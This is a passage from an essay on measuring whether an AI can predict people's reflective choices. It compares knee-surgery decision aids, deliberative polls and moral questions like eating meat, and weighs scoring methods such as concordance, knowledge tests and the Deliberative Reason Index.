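The first score is perfect before any patient has made a decision. The last is perfect because researchers have removed every patient the formula got wrong, including anyone like the woman who declined surgery because she looks after her disabled husband. Only the middle score tests the model against what patients did, and it is ten points below "no change".

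The AI may still use the ratings, since people's stated values are good evidence of what they will choose. But researchers should score its predictions against the actual choice and include the formula as another baseline. If they also want to check concordance, they should measure values again with a different method and withhold those answers from the AI.

### How far the medical analogy goes

A decision about knee replacement suits this kind of test unusually well because there are few options and most of the relevant facts are not seriously disputed. Other questions on which people might want an AI to predict their considered view often have more options or more disputed facts.

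Researchers can say exactly whether a prediction was right when the list of options is fixed. The Korean panel, for example, had to choose between resuming and halting construction. But reflection can lead people to an option nobody listed. A patient might decide to lose weight first and reconsider surgery in a year. Researchers can also miss what respondents prefer if the list is short. For a question on housing, Jang and colleagues first offered their simulated citizens two policies. When they used the original survey's longer list, 98.8 percent of the simulated citizens put a third policy among their top two, and only 2.7 percent put either of the first two there. Researchers can add "something else" and "undecided" to a list, but somebody then has to judge whether a prediction and a free-text answer mean the same thing.

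Researchers can test patients' knowledge when the facts are agreed. For example, a patient who thinks that only 20 in 100 people have less pain after a knee replacement is mistaken. Medicine has disputes too, such as how much overdiagnosis screening causes, but they are usually narrower than disputes about nuclear power or taxation. Deliberative polls on those political questions rely on briefings that somebody has judged to be balanced, so the AI is predicting what a person would choose after reading one particular briefing. Researchers could have two teams write separate briefings and randomly assign each participant to read one. If the two groups reached different conclusions, as people did when the same statin figures were presented differently, there would be no single informed opinion for the AI to predict.

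Decision aids also name the attributes in advance, such as pain relief and recovery time. This helps when patients haven't thought about the decision before, but people sometimes work out what matters only as they reason. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature of a kidney patient was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, then used them in a hard case as a sign of quality of life. The proposed test can work without a complete list of attributes, which researchers need to calculate concordance but not to check whether the AI predicted the choice.

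Patients also have to live with what they decide, so they have a reason to read the aid properly, whereas someone taking an online survey about basic income has little at stake. Intentions can also differ from actions, as researchers found when they sent the diabetes invitation to real patients. But real consequences make the later answers harder to interpret, because people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. The best decisions for this test are probably real ones with a long wait between choosing and learning the outcome.

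A few days of reflection can have different results depending on how people reflect. In a randomized trial, people thought about their careers over four days, answering nearly the same questions either by writing alone or by talking to an agent that ran on GPT-4o. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, report that in the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who wrote alone. The people whom the agent pressed most often to decide had the most doubts, though it may have pressed them because they were already hesitating. An AI that perfectly predicted how committed people would be after writing alone would therefore be somewhat wrong about the same people after a conversation.

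Researchers could at least check how carefully participants reason. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) describe a test, lasting about 12 minutes, in which people explain what they would do in two difficult situations, such as when an online influencer warns against a medicine their doctor has prescribed. The test measures how people weigh evidence and other people's interests, but even a careful reasoner may reach a different conclusion after another month of thought.

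People's answers after a few hours with a decision aid are very weak evidence of what they would endorse on full-information accounts, where the person knows what every life open to them would be like. Researchers could compare people's answers after an evening, a week and six months to see whether they settle. If an AI predicted all three well, that would be some reason to trust it a little further, but no trial could check its predictions about someone with unlimited knowledge and time.

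### Eating meat

A moral question is a harder test of the measures. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI can predict what people would think about eating meat if they spent a few weeks reading about it and discussing it. The researchers could offer four options: eating meat as before, eating less of it, giving it up, and giving up all animal products. Some people would want an option not on the list, such as eating meat only from animals that had lived well.

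Part of the knowledge test can still be used. Researchers can ask how farmers keep chickens, how much beef production adds to greenhouse gas emissions and which nutrients people may lack without meat. They would disagree about which facts a person needs to know, as they do about overdiagnosis. The test also can't grade views on how much an animal's suffering matters, which is the main question for many people, so two people could get every answer right and still disagree completely.

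The match between attitude and behaviour is much less useful here. A man might conclude that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it because his family does, or because he likes it. The MMIC would count his choice as uninformed, yet on reflection he may endorse his moral judgment and not his behaviour. Researchers should therefore ask for two predictions, one about what he will think and one about what he will do, and score them separately.

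Measuring the final choice's concordance with values stated at the start causes an even bigger problem, because it would count every real change of moral view as a mistake. Someone might rate taste at 8 out of 10 and animal suffering at 3, spend a month reading and talking, and then reverse the two ratings. A knee patient's values can change too, but decision aids mostly help people apply values they already have. With a moral question, deciding which values to hold is a large part of the reflection.

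Political scientists have a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on what people valued at the start. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, explains the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers have used with citizens' assemblies. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings, then take the gap between the two:

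index = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

If people agree about the policies as much as they agree about the considerations, the gaps are small and the index is close to 1. An average gap of 0.5 gives an index of 0. Participants can score well without reaching the same conclusion. In a discussion of meat, for example, those who cared a lot about animal suffering could rank policies one way and those who cared more about farmers' incomes could rank them another way.

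The index could show whether a group's reasoning had become more consistent after discussion. It could not show whether one man's conclusion fitted his own values, because it describes relations between people. A group whose members all misunderstood the same fact could also score highly, so the index is useful alongside the knowledge test but can't replace it.

The first answer, the locked prediction, the randomized comparison and the later question carry over best, because they don't require anyone to know the right answer about meat. Researchers would still compare the AI's predictions with a prediction of "no change" and look mainly at the people who changed their minds. The later question would need care, since someone who had spent three months as a vegetarian might defend the decision partly because of the effort it had taken, and someone who had gone back to meat might have found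 reasons to feel comfortable about it.

The two decisions also differ morally. If a well-informed patient turns down a new knee because she would rather avoid the risk, it is hard to say that she has made a mistake, since she bears most of the consequences. Eating meat also affects animals, so an AI could correctly predict that someone would endorse it after months of careful thought, and that person could still be wrong.
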